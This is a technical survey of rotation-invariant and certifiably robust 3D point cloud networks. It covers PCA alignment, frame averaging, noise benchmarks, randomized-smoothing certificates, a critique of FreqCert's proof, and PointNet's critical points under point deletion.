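Franzen, Filling and Wand (2026), in *Discretizing Group-Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Geometry in Feature Space*, group points with similar surroundings and do the computation once per group. With this method, networks for rotations and shifts trained roughly ten times faster at similar accuracy on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. The grouped network only approximates the original, and it could be exactly invariant only if the clustering formed the same groups in every pose.

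Accuracy has improved less. The *Clebsch-Gordan Transformer* (2025), which lets every point exchange features of several degrees with every other point, scored 85.9% on ModelNet40, or 89.3% without its local attention. In the same comparison, an SE(3)-Transformer scored 88.1% and an ordinary DGCNN 92.9%. All of these networks trained on rotated objects. Under z/SO(3), *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) reports 91.8% for an ordinary DGCNN that receives each object in a standard pose and 89.5% for VN-DGCNN.

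### Turning a cloud and seeing another side

A rotation certificate guarantees that a model's label stays the same when the object is rotated, whether or not the label is correct. VN-DGCNN mislabels 10.5% of the ModelNet40 test objects, about 260 of them, and rotating those objects cannot correct their labels.

Invariance can also discard useful information. Scanned furniture usually stands upright, so knowing which way is up helps to identify it. On the easiest version of ScanObjectNN, with 128 points per object, the SE(3)-Transformer scored 72.8%. When Fuchs and colleagues also gave the network each point's height as a scalar input, it scored 85.0%. With that input, however, only rotations about the vertical axis are guaranteed to leave the label unchanged. That may be acceptable for a vehicle, if another method covers small tilts, but not for a robot's gripper.

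The larger gap is the assumption that the whole cloud turns rigidly, so that the new cloud is exactly XR. This fails when a real object turns in front of a sensor, whether the network uses estimated normals or vector features. For example, a LiDAR sensor facing the front of a car records the bonnet and grille, but after the car turns 90 degrees it records the doors. No rotation turns one set of points into the other, so f(XR) = f(X) does not apply. The average position of the recorded points also moves, which changes how the network centres the cloud.

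Experiments on partial views support the distinction. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* simulates a partial view by removing the points that a camera in a random direction could not see. Networks with built-in invariance or equivariance had features that barely changed under pure rotation, but they showed no consistent advantage over ordinary networks in this test. In *REVNET* (2026), which is about filling in missing parts of scanned objects, two equivariant networks failed to recover a reasonable shape from fewer than ten points. An ordinary network trained on cars in a standard pose can output a typical car, but an equivariant network must also infer the pose from those few points.

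Equivariant features work better when the two point clouds share more points. Chen and colleagues used EPN to match overlapping fragments of real indoor scans taken from different camera positions, with an average recall of 97.6%. The standard was lenient, requiring only 5% of the proposed point matches to be correct to within 10 centimetres. The result is empirical and comes with no proof.

The assumption also fails when an object turns while its surroundings stay still, as when a chair tips over on a fixed floor. Kim and colleagues placed ModelNet40 chairs in random poses in a scanned hallway, and their network, trained only on real rooms, still labelled the chairs correctly. The network computes its features from small neighbourhoods, so features from neighbourhoods entirely on the chair stay the same when the chair turns. Features from neighbourhoods that include both chair and floor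 do change, and the proof does not cover them.

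## Aligning the input by principal component analysis

A program can rotate each cloud to a standard pose before passing it to any ordinary network, so the layers themselves don't need to be invariant to rotation. If every rotated copy of an object ends up in the same pose, the network receives the same input each time and must return the same label. Programs usually find this pose by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points spread most and least.

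### Finding the pose

For a cloud of N points pᵢ, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the average position m and subtract it from every point.
2. Form the 3×3 covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − m)(pᵢ − m)ᵀ.
3. Find the three perpendicular eigenvectors of C, each of length 1. The eigenvalue of each one is the variance of the points in that direction. Sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and make them the columns of a matrix U.
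4. Replace each point by Uᵀ(pᵢ − m), its coordinates along the three new axes.

For example, the four points (2, 2, 0), (−2, −2, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) have mean zero. They spread most along the diagonal through (1, 1, 0), with variance 4, and next most along (1, −1, 0), with variance 1. The aligned points are (±2.83, 0, 0) and (0, ±1.41, 0). Rotating the original cloud by 45° about the vertical axis gives (0, ±2.83, 0) and (±1.41, 0, 0). The points now spread most along the y-axis, and step 4 returns the same aligned points.

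As with local reference frames, the eigenvectors turn with the object, so a rotation R changes U to RU. The new coordinates of a point are (RU)ᵀR(pᵢ − m) = UᵀRᵀR(pᵢ − m) = Uᵀ(pᵢ − m), the same as the old ones. Using one rotation for the whole object, unlike using separate local frames, loses no information about its shape.

### Four poses or twenty-four

The proof assumes that U is unique, but the sign of each axis is arbitrary, as it is in local frames. Three axes with two possible signs each give eight versions of U, of which four are rotations and four also reflect the object into its mirror image. *A general framework for rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (2024) points out that the program's choice among them can change when the object rotates. A network that receives only one version is therefore not exactly invariant. The network must instead treat the possible poses as an unordered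 set.

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Endowing Deep 3D Models with Rotation Invariance Based on Principal Component Analysis*, run the network on all eight versions. They combine the eight sets of features with an attention layer and then average the results. Neither step depends on the order of the versions. Because the eight include mirror images, the network gives the same output for an object and its mirror image, such as a left and a right glove. Using only the four rotations would avoid this problem and halve the computation.

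Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021) generalise the idea in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*. They define a frame as a set of rotations that is computed from the cloud and turns with the object. Averaging a network's output over the frame gives an exactly invariant result, because the set of aligned clouds is the same for every starting pose. With PCA the frame has four rotations, so a prediction takes four network runs, compared with hundreds or thousands for a vote over SO(3). They proved that averaging over a frame preserves the range of functions the network can approximate. In one test, networks predicted the direction perpendicular to the surface at each point, where an error of 0 is perfect. DGCNN trained on unrotated objects had an error of 0.070 on unrotated test objects and 0.193 on rotated ones. With frame averaging the errors were 0.067 and 0.069, about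 half those of the Vector Neurons version of DGCNN.

Sorting the axes by eigenvalue can also align similar objects differently. A tall, narrow bookcase spreads most vertically and a low, wide one horizontally, so sorting leaves one on its side relative to the other. Li, Fujiwara and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at Rotation-invariant Deep Point Cloud Analysis*, therefore consider all six orders of the axes as well as the four sign choices, which makes 24 poses. A small network, the pose selector, gives each pose a weight, and the classifier receives the weighted sum of the 24 clouds. This sum is usually not a rotated copy of the object. For example, with equal weights the 24 poses would cancel and every point would land at the centre.

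The selector's output also depends on the order of the 24 input poses. Li and colleagues remove this dependence by averaging the predictions over the 24 possible orders, each generated from a different starting pose. The table gives ModelNet40 accuracy on freely rotated objects, with DGCNN as the classifier.

| Method | Points | Network runs | Exactly invariant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, one pose | 2,048 | 1 | no | 89.1% |
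| Xiao and colleagues, eight poses | 2,048 | 8 | yes | 89.8% |
| Li and colleagues, one order | 1,024 | 1 | no | 90.2% |
| Li and colleagues, 24 orders | 1,024 | 24 | yes | 91.6% |

In exact arithmetic, the 89.8% and 91.6% are certified accuracies over all of SO(3), provided that no object has two equal eigenvalues. The second is higher than the 91.2% of RIConv++. On real scans from a version of ScanObjectNN that includes background points, Li and colleagues reached 86.7% in any pose, while an ordinary DGCNN scored 87.3% on aligned objects and 17.7% on rotated ones. *Deep Positional and Relational Feature Learning for Rotation-Invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2020) expands each aligned cloud into 120 poses based on the symmetries of the icosahedron, because PCA does not always align objects of the same category.

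A rule can instead fix the signs, so that the network runs only once. *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization* (2025), which is about training robots, scores how asymmetric the cloud is along each axis and uses the score to choose the sign. Such a rule is unreliable for symmetric objects. For example, a wide rectangular table has two horizontal main axes and a vertical third one. It extends equally far in both directions along the first axis, so tiny differences between the points decide that axis's sign. If the program then chooses the third axis's direction to make U a rotation, flipping the first axis also flips the third, and the table ends up upside down.

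### One added point can turn the whole object

The principal axes of the whole cloud, like those of a local frame, are unstable when two eigenvalues are close. With a square table, for example, a slight change to the points can rotate the two horizontal axes to any angle.

Take a cloud of 1,000 points with variances of 0.10 along the first axis and 0.09 along the second. An attacker adds one point at distance 5 from the centre, at 45° between these two axes. Its squared distance is 25, so it adds about 25/1,000 = 0.025 of variance along its own direction. Since that direction is halfway between the axes, half of this goes to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix and half to the entries that link the axes:

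| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | 0.1125 | 0.0125 |
| Second axis | 0.0125 | 0.1025 |

The main axis of this matrix lies at an angle θ from the old one, where

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.0125 / (0.1125 − 0.1025) = 2.5

so θ is about 34°. The program then turns all 1,000 original points by 34° before the network receives them. The perturbation size is 1, the smallest possible. Without alignment, the added point would leave the other points where they were. Exact invariance to rotation has therefore created a weakness to a single added point.

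Scaling the cloud to fit inside a sphere of radius 1 does not help, because scaling leaves the axes unchanged. Discarding points beyond distance 1 helps, since a single point can then turn the axes by only about 3°, but 25 points added at distance 1 in the same direction as before would again turn them by 34°.

Averaging over the four poses does not solve the problem, because they all turn together. The 24 poses of Li and colleagues cover one special case, but not a turn of 34°. If the attacker puts the point on the second axis instead, that axis gains 0.025 of variance and swaps places with the first. The 24 poses include both orders of the axes, so the set hardly changes.

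Xiao and colleagues found that, in more than 80% of clouds, each eigenvalue was less than 0.8 times the next larger one. The example has a ratio of 0.9, so it represents a minority of objects. But with variances of 0.10 and 0.08, the same added point would turn the main axis by 26°. Even without an attacker, the axes of two clouds sampled from the same ModelNet40 design differed by 9.5° on average. Puny and colleagues also warn that a small change can change the frame a lot when two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

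### No standard pose is continuous

Replacing PCA with another alignment rule would not remove these jumps. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that, for three or more points in three dimensions, every rule that assigns the same pose to all rotated copies of a cloud has some clouds whose pose changes abruptly under arbitrarily small movements of the points.

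The simplest case is two points in a plane, which can be aligned by rotating the plane about the centre until the first point lies on the positive x-axis. This fails when the first point passes through the centre, because its direction reverses and the aligned second point jumps to the opposite side.

Every other rule also fails. If the sum of the two points' squared distances from the centre is fixed, their possible positions form a three-dimensional sphere, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an ordinary sphere's surface. Treating rotated copies as the same leaves an ordinary sphere of shapes. A continuous rule would choose one pose for each shape, and these poses would form a copy of the ordinary sphere inside the three-dimensional one. Any such copy can shrink continuously to a point inside the three-dimensional sphere. Treating rotated copies as the same during this shrinking would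 shrink the ordinary sphere to a point within its own surface, which is impossible.

The theorem applies to clouds whose points have a fixed order. Dym and colleagues leave open whether a continuous standard pose exists for unordered clouds, but the pose given by PCA jumps in either case. The theorem also does not establish how many real objects lie near a jump. The aligned classifier can change its label abruptly even if the network inside it is smooth, so a proof that the network tolerates small shifts does not carry over to the aligned classifier without a separate bound on how far the axes can turn.

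Averaging over several poses does not necessarily restore continuity. Dym and colleagues proved that no frame with a limited number of equally weighted rotations can do so in two dimensions, and they conjecture the same for three dimensions.

### Poses with weights

Weighted frames avoid the jumps by giving a pose less weight as it becomes less well defined. In the plane, each point defines a pose, the rotation that puts the point on the positive x-axis, and the pose's weight falls to zero as the point approaches the centre. The pose still flips when the point crosses the centre, but its weight is then zero, so the weighted average of the network's outputs does not jump.

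In three dimensions, each candidate pose comes from an ordered pair of points. The rotation puts the first point on the x-axis and the second in the xy-plane. The first point's weight is proportional to its distance from the centre. The second point's weight is proportional to the area of the parallelogram it spans with the first, which is zero when the two lie on one line through the centre.

A single added point has much less influence here than with PCA. If the other 1,000 points in the example lie 0.45 from the centre on average, the point at distance 5 gets about 1% of the weight as first point and a similar share as second, so about 98% of the weight stays with poses defined only by the original points. The added point still affects the network directly, because it is part of the input in every pose.

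This takes a lot of computation, because a cloud of N points has N(N − 1) poses, or about a million for 1,024 points. Drawing poses at random according to their weights would reduce the number but add sampling error. Dym and colleagues tested weighted frames only for a different symmetry, the order of the points. They converted handwritten digits into clouds of 100 points and classified them with a network that depends on point order. Sorting the points from left to right gave 85.6% accuracy. Averaging over 25 random orders from a weighted frame gave about 88.5%, but using just one gave about 75%.

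Continuity is also weaker than a certificate, because a continuous function can still change steeply. Dym and colleagues leave open how large a frame must be to limit the rate of change. A vote over all of SO(3) is also continuous, and it already comes with a certificate against rotation.

### Networks that did not train on aligned clouds

In November 2026, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* tested whether PCA can make an existing network robust to rotation without retraining. The test used 300 ModelNet40 objects from ten categories. The program sorted the axes by eigenvalue and set the signs of the first two axes using the sum of the cubed coordinates along each. It assigned each object to the category whose training objects, aligned the same way, had average features closest to its own. PointTransformer and PointMLP in the table are newer networks without built-in invariance.

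| Network | Unrotated | Unrotated, aligned | Turned 120° | Turned 120°, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90% | 58% | 61% | 58% |
| PointNet++ | 89% | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| DGCNN | 94% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| PointTransformer | 92% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| PointMLP | 91% | 87% | 86% | 86% |

Alignment kept accuracy within two percentage points across all angles, but even at 120° it improved only DGCNN and PointTransformer, and only slightly. These networks had not been trained on aligned clouds, which probably explains most of the loss. When Xiao and colleagues trained PointNet on aligned clouds, it reached 86.2% on all 40 categories in any pose. The 58% obtained by adding alignment to an already trained network is therefore not the limit of the method.

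The benchmark also reports that alignment makes networks more fragile to noise, because noise disturbs the eigenvectors. Its average results for the five networks don't show this. Random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points with alignment and 23 without it. The aligned networks were less accurate under noise (53% compared with 68%), but they were also less accurate without noise. DGCNN did become more fragile, losing 16 points with alignment and 9 without it.

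Independent noise on every point largely averages out in the covariance matrix. In the 1,000-point example, noise of this size would typically turn the main axis by about 4°, compared with 34° for the single distant point. Missing surfaces probably matter more than this noise. If a sensor records only the front of a cabinet, the variance from front to back shrinks. This can change the order of the axes, and with it the standard pose.

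## Small shifts of every point: the cost of built-in invariance and the certificates available

Sensor noise moves each point of a cloud slightly in its own direction. No rotation produces such a change, so a certificate against rotation does not cover it. Networks with built-in rotation invariance also tend to be more sensitive to noise than ordinary networks.

### Noise tests on ten networks

*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* compared five standard networks with five that have built-in invariance or equivariance: RIConv, RIConv++, RISurConv and the Vector Neurons (VN) versions of PointNet and DGCNN. The tests used 1,024-point clouds from computer-aided designs (ModelNet40 and ShapeNet) and from scans of products (ABO), indoor objects (ScanObjectNN) and buildings (S3DIS). The researchers trained each network on ten categories per dataset (seven for S3DIS). They then rotated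 the test objects, added noise, or removed the points that a camera in a random direction could not see.

The noise shifted each coordinate by a random amount with standard deviation σ, from 0.005 to 0.05, for objects of radius 1. To measure its effect, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the features that a network computes for the whole cloud with and without the disturbance. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Drift is the fall in this similarity from a milder setting to the harshest one, from σ = 0.005 to 0.05 for noise and from 80° to 120° for rotation.

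Under rotation about the vertical axis on ModelNet40, the five invariant and equivariant networks drifted by at most 0.002, while the standard networks drifted by 0.024 to 0.259. Under noise, the ranking nearly reversed.

| Network | Built-in symmetry | Noise drift, ModelNet40 | Noise drift, ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | none | 0.105 | 0.367 |
| PointNet | none | 0.143 | 0.485 |
| PointTransformer | none | 0.149 | 0.428 |
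| PointMLP | none | 0.264 | 0.388 |
| PointNet++ | none | 0.454 | 0.844 |
| VN-DGCNN | equivariant | 0.154 | 0.536 |
| VN-PointNet | equivariant | 0.332 | 0.576 |
| RIConv | invariant | 0.447 | 0.712 |
| RISurConv | invariant | 0.529 | 0.744 |
| RIConv++ | invariant | 0.537 | 0.774 |

The three invariant networks were among the most sensitive on every dataset except S3DIS. The fairest comparison is between each Vector Neurons network and its ordinary counterpart, because their designs are similar. The equivariant version drifted more in nine of the ten pairings of network and dataset, all except PointNet on S3DIS.

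PointNet++ has no built-in invariance and still drifted a lot, so part of the problem probably comes from relying on small neighbourhoods. With 1,024 points spread over a sphere of radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.11 apart. Noise with σ = 0.05 typically moves two points by about 0.12 relative to each other, so the direction from a point to its neighbour becomes close to random, as do the angles that RIConv++ and similar networks compute.

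Drift measures how much a network's features change, and the predicted label can stay the same even when they change a lot. But ranking the networks by accuracy under each disturbance gave a similar order to ranking them by drift, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98.

### Training for invariance instead

The same benchmark tested whether training can make the networks less sensitive to noise. For each training object, the researchers made a randomly rotated copy, a noisy copy and a copy with hidden points removed. They added a penalty that grows as the copies' features move away from the original's. They then tested the networks on ModelNet40-C, a separate collection of ModelNet40 objects with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy for ten categories, averaged over all the corruptions.

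| Network | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RIConv++ | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| PointMLP | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| PointNet++ | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| DGCNN | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| RISurConv | 69.1% | 60.9% |
| VN-DGCNN | 64.6% | 60.6% |

RIConv++ therefore matched the best standard networks. It averaged 82.1% over three training runs, against 82.3% for PointNet++, and which network scored higher varied from run to run. On the benchmark's own noise test, the penalty raised the accuracy of RIConv++ by 15.7 percentage points and left DGCNN almost unchanged. Much of RIConv++'s weakness to noise thus came from its training. The Vector Neurons networks gained nothing on ModelNet40-C. Training RISurConv with the penalty failed in all three runs, but succeeded when the penalty was phased in over the first ten epochs.

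Several of the ModelNet40-C corruptions that the paper calls unseen resemble the training copies. Nearly all the improvement came from two corruptions that remove parts of the surface. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on simulated LiDAR scans and by 10.5 on objects with hidden parts. It stayed below 30% on clouds with added background points, which resemble none of the training copies.

The researchers also retrained the five standard networks on objects turned by up to 270° either way about each axis, and compared them with RIConv++ at 36 angles about each of four kinds of axis. On average, PointMLP was 3.7 percentage points less accurate than RIConv++ and PointNet++ was 10.4 points less, with the other three in between. The gap was nearly the same at every angle, including zero, so training on a wider range of rotations had removed the weak angles but lowered accuracy somewhat everywhere.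 Retraining reduced DGCNN's accuracy from 95.0% to 84.7% on undisturbed objects and from 87.3% to 72.0% under noise with σ = 0.05. Training an ordinary network to ignore rotation can therefore also make it more sensitive to noise.

None of this comes with a proof. The tests leave gaps of 10 degrees between angles, and average accuracy can stay steady while individual labels change, because one object may become wrong at the angle where another becomes right. The invariant networks have a certificate against rotation but, as the tables show, no special protection against noise, so small shifts need separate certificates.

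### Two ways to limit small shifts

An ℓ∞ certificate limits how far each coordinate can move. An ℓ2 certificate limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared distances the points move.

Lorenz and colleagues used 3DCertify to prove ℓ∞ certificates for shifts of up to 0.01 per coordinate. The results depended heavily on how they trained PointNet. Adversarial training alters each training cloud in the direction that most increases the network's error. Provable training passes a box of possible shifts through the network and trains on the worst scores the box allows. The table gives results for 64-point ModelNet40 clouds. The last column is approximate because it multiplies accuracy by certified ratio.

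| Pooling | Training | Accuracy | Certified ratio | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | ordinary | 85.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Max | adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 19% |
| Max | provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 71% |
| Average | ordinary | 81.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% | 38% |
| Average | provable | 72.7% | 85.3% | 62% |

The zeros may come from loose bounds rather than weak networks. Provable training optimizes the network for tight bounds as well as stable predictions, but it lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points. Adversarial training does little to tighten the bounds on max pooling, and with 256 points the certified ratio of adversarially trained networks fell to 3.2%, compared with 84.7% for provable training.

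A limit of 0.01 is small compared with the benchmark's noise. Even at the mildest level, σ = 0.005, about 5% of coordinates move by more than 0.01. In a 64-point cloud, that is about nine of the 192 coordinates, so almost every noisy copy falls outside the certified box.

ℓ2 certificates come directly from the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, in which the classifier votes over copies with random noise on every coordinate. Chu and colleagues report the certified accuracies below for PointNet on ModelNet40, at 99.9% confidence. The last column gives the movement of each point when a total length of 0.1 is shared equally.

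| Points | Total length up to 0.05 | Total length up to 0.1 | Movement per point at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.1% | 61.9% | 0.025 |
| 64 | 82.2% | 70.8% | 0.0125 |
| 256 | 84.2% | 77.3% | 0.006 |

Part of the rise with cloud size may come from measuring attacks in ℓ2, since the same total length leaves less movement for each point. The total length of random noise, by contrast, grows with cloud size. It is about σ√(3N) for N points, so the benchmark's mildest noise, σ = 0.005, has a length of about 0.07 with 64 points, 0.14 with 256 and 0.28 with 1,024. A certificate of 0.1 therefore covers that noise on a 64-point cloud but not on a 256-point one. At σ = 0.05 and 1,024 points, the length is about 2.8.

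Certificates cover the worst shift of a given length, which random noise rarely produces, so they are stricter than random noise requires. In the benchmark, DGCNN lost only about eight percentage points of accuracy at σ = 0.05. For ordinary sensor noise, a test on noisy data gives a more useful estimate of accuracy than a certificate, which matters when someone may be choosing the shifts.

### Smoothing that takes account of invariance

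A small rotation can be a large perturbation in ℓ2 distance. In Schuchardt and Günnemann's ModelNet40 test, the square root of the sum of the points' squared distances from the centre averaged 19.17. Rotating such a cloud by 2° about a typical axis moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 0.55, several times the radii in the table above. If the classifier is rotation-invariant, the rotation cannot change the label, so the certificate can leave the rotation out of the calculation.

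The argument has two steps. Let XR again be the cloud X turned by a rotation R, g a rotation-invariant base classifier and E the random noise. When the smoothed classifier f receives XR, it votes over the labels

g(XR + E) = g((X + ERᵀ)R) = g(X + ERᵀ)

The noise has the same distribution in every direction, so ERᵀ has the same distribution as E. The vote shares for XR and X are therefore equal, and f is rotation-invariant too.

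Now suppose that smoothing certifies f for every change to X shorter than r, and an attacker supplies some other cloud X′. If any rotation R brings X′R within r of X, then f gives X′R the certified label. By invariance, it also gives X′ that label. The certificate thus covers every X′ for which

min over R of ‖X′R − X‖ < r

A standard formula gives the best R from the 3×3 matrix XᵀX′. Invariance to translation enlarges the certificate in the same way, because the average shift no longer counts. Moving all 64 points of a cloud by 0.1 in the same direction gives a perturbation of length 0.8, but subtracting the average shift reduces that length to zero.

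For example, suppose r is 0.3 and an attacker moves the points by a total length of 0.1, then turns the object by 10°. For a cloud of the average size in that test, the combined change has a length of about 2.7, so the ordinary certificate does not cover it. Turning the object back leaves a change of 0.1, so the invariance-aware certificate still applies. The same is true for a turn of 180°.

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this on ModelNet40 with a DGCNN that averages its outputs over the possible principal component analysis (PCA) poses. They smoothed it with σ = 0.1, moved the points by a random change of total length 0.1, and rotated the result by up to 10°. At a 2° rotation, the ordinary method could certify almost none of the altered clouds, because 10,000 noisy copies allow a certified radius of at most about 0.32 at this σ, even if the model classifies them all the same way. The invariance-aware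 certificate covered nearly the same share of clouds at every angle.

They also derived the best possible certificate for a rotation-invariant classifier, by finding the invariant classifier that an attack would damage most. It is strictly stronger than the simple version unless the altered cloud is an exact rotation of the original. The difference is large when the whole cloud is tiny compared with the noise. In one two-dimensional case, the certified length rose from 0.4 to 0.73. But real objects are much larger than any noise that leaves them recognisable, and in the point cloud rotation tests the stronger version certified no case that the simple version could not. For translation, they proved that the simple version is already the best possible.

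Smoothing also gives a valid certificate despite the jumps in PCA alignment, because it adds the noise before the alignment and treats everything after the noise as one base classifier. If the jumps change many predicted labels, the vote margin and the certified radius shrink.

The base classifier must be exactly invariant, however, and RIConv++ as implemented is not, because of ties and unstable axes. Voting over random rotations avoids this requirement. If each copy of the input receives both a uniformly random rotation from SO(3) and random noise, the vote shares are the same for every starting pose, for any network. The ℓ2 proof still applies because it allows base classifiers that make random choices. One vote would then certify an ordinary network against any rotation combined with small shifts.

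### Tasks whose answer should turn with the object

A classifier's label should stay the same when the object turns, but other outputs, such as the predicted path of a moving object or the forces on a molecule's atoms, should turn with it. Robustness usually means that the output barely changes, so under that definition a correctly turned output would be a failure. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) proposes a definition that fits both cases.

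They measure the size of an attack after aligning the altered input with the original as well as possible, as in the formula above. They show that this is the only measure that meets three conditions:

- It gives the same value for every turned copy of the altered input.
- It never exceeds the original distance.
- It is otherwise as large as possible.

They undo the rotation before comparing outputs. If the attacker turned the object by 30°, the predicted path, turned back by 30°, must be close to the original path.

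The paper then proves that a model satisfies this definition if it has the same equivariance as the task and an ordinary certificate against small changes. An equivariant network therefore needs no new kind of proof, provided that smoothing preserves its equivariance. The paper gives conditions for this, which depend partly on how the noisy predictions are combined. An average of predicted vectors rotates with the object, but a median computed separately for each coordinate generally does not.

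The task must have the same symmetry as the model. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a distance that ignores rotation cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

### Splitting a cloud by frequency

Voting over parts of a cloud can certify against a few altered points because most parts contain none of them. Small shifts of every point change every part. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) nevertheless proposes a voting method, FreqCert, for ℓ2 shifts.

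FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives closer pairs stronger links. It then computes the eigenvectors of this graph's Laplacian matrix, each of which assigns one number to every point. In low-frequency eigenvectors the numbers change slowly across the object, for example from the nose of an airplane to its tail, and in high-frequency ones they change sharply between neighbours. The method keeps the 128 lowest frequencies and finds, for each point, the frequency at which that point has its largest value. It divides the frequencies into 32 bands and draws a sub-cloud of 128 points for each band, favouring points whose main frequency lies near the band's centre. A network labels each sub-cloud, and FreqCert outputs the most common label.

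Zhou and colleagues report certificates on ModelNet40 for shifts with a total length up to about 0.12, whereas their randomized smoothing baseline certified nothing beyond 0.02. They argue that a small enough shift leaves each point's main frequency unchanged, so the sub-clouds keep the same points and the votes don't change.

The last step of this argument fails because the network may label a sub-cloud differently when its points move, even if it still contains the same points. For example, a network could label the exact original sub-clouds "chair" and anything else "lamp". All 32 votes would then be for "chair", but moving every point by a millionth could turn them all to "lamp". The theorem places no condition on the network, so it cannot exclude this case.

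The proof also treats the eigenvectors as fixed while the points move. In the actual method, moving the points changes the link strengths and sometimes which points are neighbours, so the eigenvectors change too. When two frequencies are nearly equal, as they often are in symmetric objects, a tiny change can completely mix their eigenvectors, just as it can rotate the horizontal PCA axes of a square table. The formula includes only the gap between the frequencies the method keeps and those it discards, and that gap does not prevent mixing among the 128 it keeps.

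Several steps of the algebra are wrong as well:

- The proof uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2, which is false for every positive x.
- The main radius is 64 times larger than the proof's own threshold for a single point supports. Correcting this alone would reduce 0.12 to about 0.002.
- The proof allows 15 of the 32 votes to change, which is safe only if all 32 agreed at the start.

FreqCert's published radii are therefore not certificates, but its results against actual attacks do not depend on the proof. With DGCNN as the network, it kept 74.8% accuracy against a standard gradient attack of total length 1.25, compared with 68.6% for DUP-Net, which removes outlying points, though these figures are only upper bounds on robustness.

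ℓ2 certificates for point clouds existed before FreqCert, which Zhou and colleagues describe as, to their knowledge, the first certification framework for point clouds under continuous ℓ2 perturbations. Their own smoothing baseline provides such certificates. Chu and colleagues published others in 2022 and credit Fischer, Baader and Vechev with an earlier ℓ2 defence in 2021. The smoothing proof applies to any base classifier, including one that uses neighbouring points, as long as the number of points stays fixed. It therefore holds even when noise disrupts the links between neighbours, which Zhou and colleagues argue invalidates smoothing.

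The baseline in the FreqCert paper probably did badly because its noise level, σ = 0.5, hides most of the shape of an object of radius 1. Schuchardt and Günnemann found that only much smaller values of σ kept accuracy above 50%. Chu and colleagues certified 77.3% of test objects at a length of 0.1, five times the length at which the FreqCert baseline stopped, although they used a different network and only 256 points.

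## Max pooling, critical points and robustness to deleted points

A cloud can lose points when a passing lorry hides part of a car from a LiDAR sensor, or when an attacker who can edit the cloud deletes points of their choice. Deletion reduces the number of points without moving the rest, so certificates against small shifts do not cover it. PointNet has some built-in protection because many points do not affect the output of its max pooling.

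### The critical set and the upper-bound shape

Qi and colleagues stated this protection as a theorem about a PointNet without T-Nets. For a network with K pooled features, each cloud S has a critical set C of at most K of its points and a larger set N, called the upper-bound shape. Every cloud that contains all of C and lies within N gives the same output as S.

To prove this, let C contain, for each feature, one point of S that gives the largest value. C has at most K points, and fewer if one point gives the largest value for several features. Let N be the set of all positions in space where no feature exceeds its pooled value in u(S). If a cloud contains C and lies within N, its pooled features are at least as large as those of S because it contains C, and no larger because it lies within N. The pooled features are therefore equal, and the classification head returns the same scores.

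The standard PointNet has K = 1,024 pooled features, so the points in a 1,024-point cloud could all be critical under the limit of K points. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, counted the critical points of 1,000 ModelNet objects and typically found 450 to 500 out of 2,048. If the network uses T-Nets, the critical set must also include the points that supply the maxima inside them.

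The table shows a cloud of five points and three features. Suppose the score for "chair" is the sum of the first two pooled features and the score for "lamp" is the third.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| e | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Largest value | 9 (from a) | 6 (from b) | 7 (from d) |

The critical set is {a, b, d}, and "chair" wins 15 to 7. Deleting c changes nothing. Deleting a lowers the first feature to 8, which b now supplies, and "chair" still wins 14 to 7. Deleting a critical point changes the scores but may not change the label.

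A model's label can stay the same even when its scores change. *MiSS* (2026) describes a search for the smallest group of regions in a cloud that is enough to preserve the label. It tests each group under random perturbations, so its statistical guarantee does not cover an attacker who picks the worst perturbation.

### Random deletion and chosen deletion

When Qi and colleagues removed half the points, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell by at most 3.8 percentage points. The accuracy of VoxNet, which divides space into a grid of small cells, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%.

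Qi and colleagues credit the critical set for PointNet's tolerance of random point deletion, but the theorem explains only a small part of it. If 475 of 2,048 points are critical, deleting 20 random points leaves all the critical points in place only about 0.5% of the time. PointNet tolerates random deletion mainly because another point usually has a feature value close to the one that was lost. When half the points are deleted at random, at least one of a feature's two largest values survives in three quarters of cases. An attacker who deletes the 50 points with the largest values can reduce the feature's maximum to what was its 51st-largest value.

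Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, looked for the points whose deletion most increases a network's error. Deletion has no gradient, so they approximated it by moving a point towards the centre of the cloud, where it contributes little to the object's shape. They scored each point by the gradient of the network's error along that path. Their attack deletes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the scores and repeats.

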